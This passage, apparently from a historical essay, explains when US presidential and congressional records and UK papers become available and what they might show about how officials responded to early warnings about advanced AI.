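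American presidential records open sooner. Under the Presidential Records Act of 1978, the public can request them five years after a president leaves office, though he can keep confidential advice closed for up to 12 years. Obama's papers opened to requests in January 2022, and those from Trump's first term in January 2026. Biden's will follow in January 2030. The House of Representatives, though, keeps most committee records closed for 30 years, so staff papers on the 2018 hearing about general AI may not appear until the late 2040s.

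The Obama and Trump papers could show whether anyone kept watching for the milestones described in the 2016 report, and whether GPT-3's release in 2020 caused any alarm. In London the most useful papers would be notes of the conversations Phillips remembers. If his team wrote to ministers and got no answer, inattention would become a much stronger explanation. If officials advised against raising the subject because it would sound absurd, there would be direct evidence for the ridicule explanation, which it now lacks. Drafts of Johnson's 2019 speech might also show whether Cummings or anyone else offered him a more serious passage on AI.
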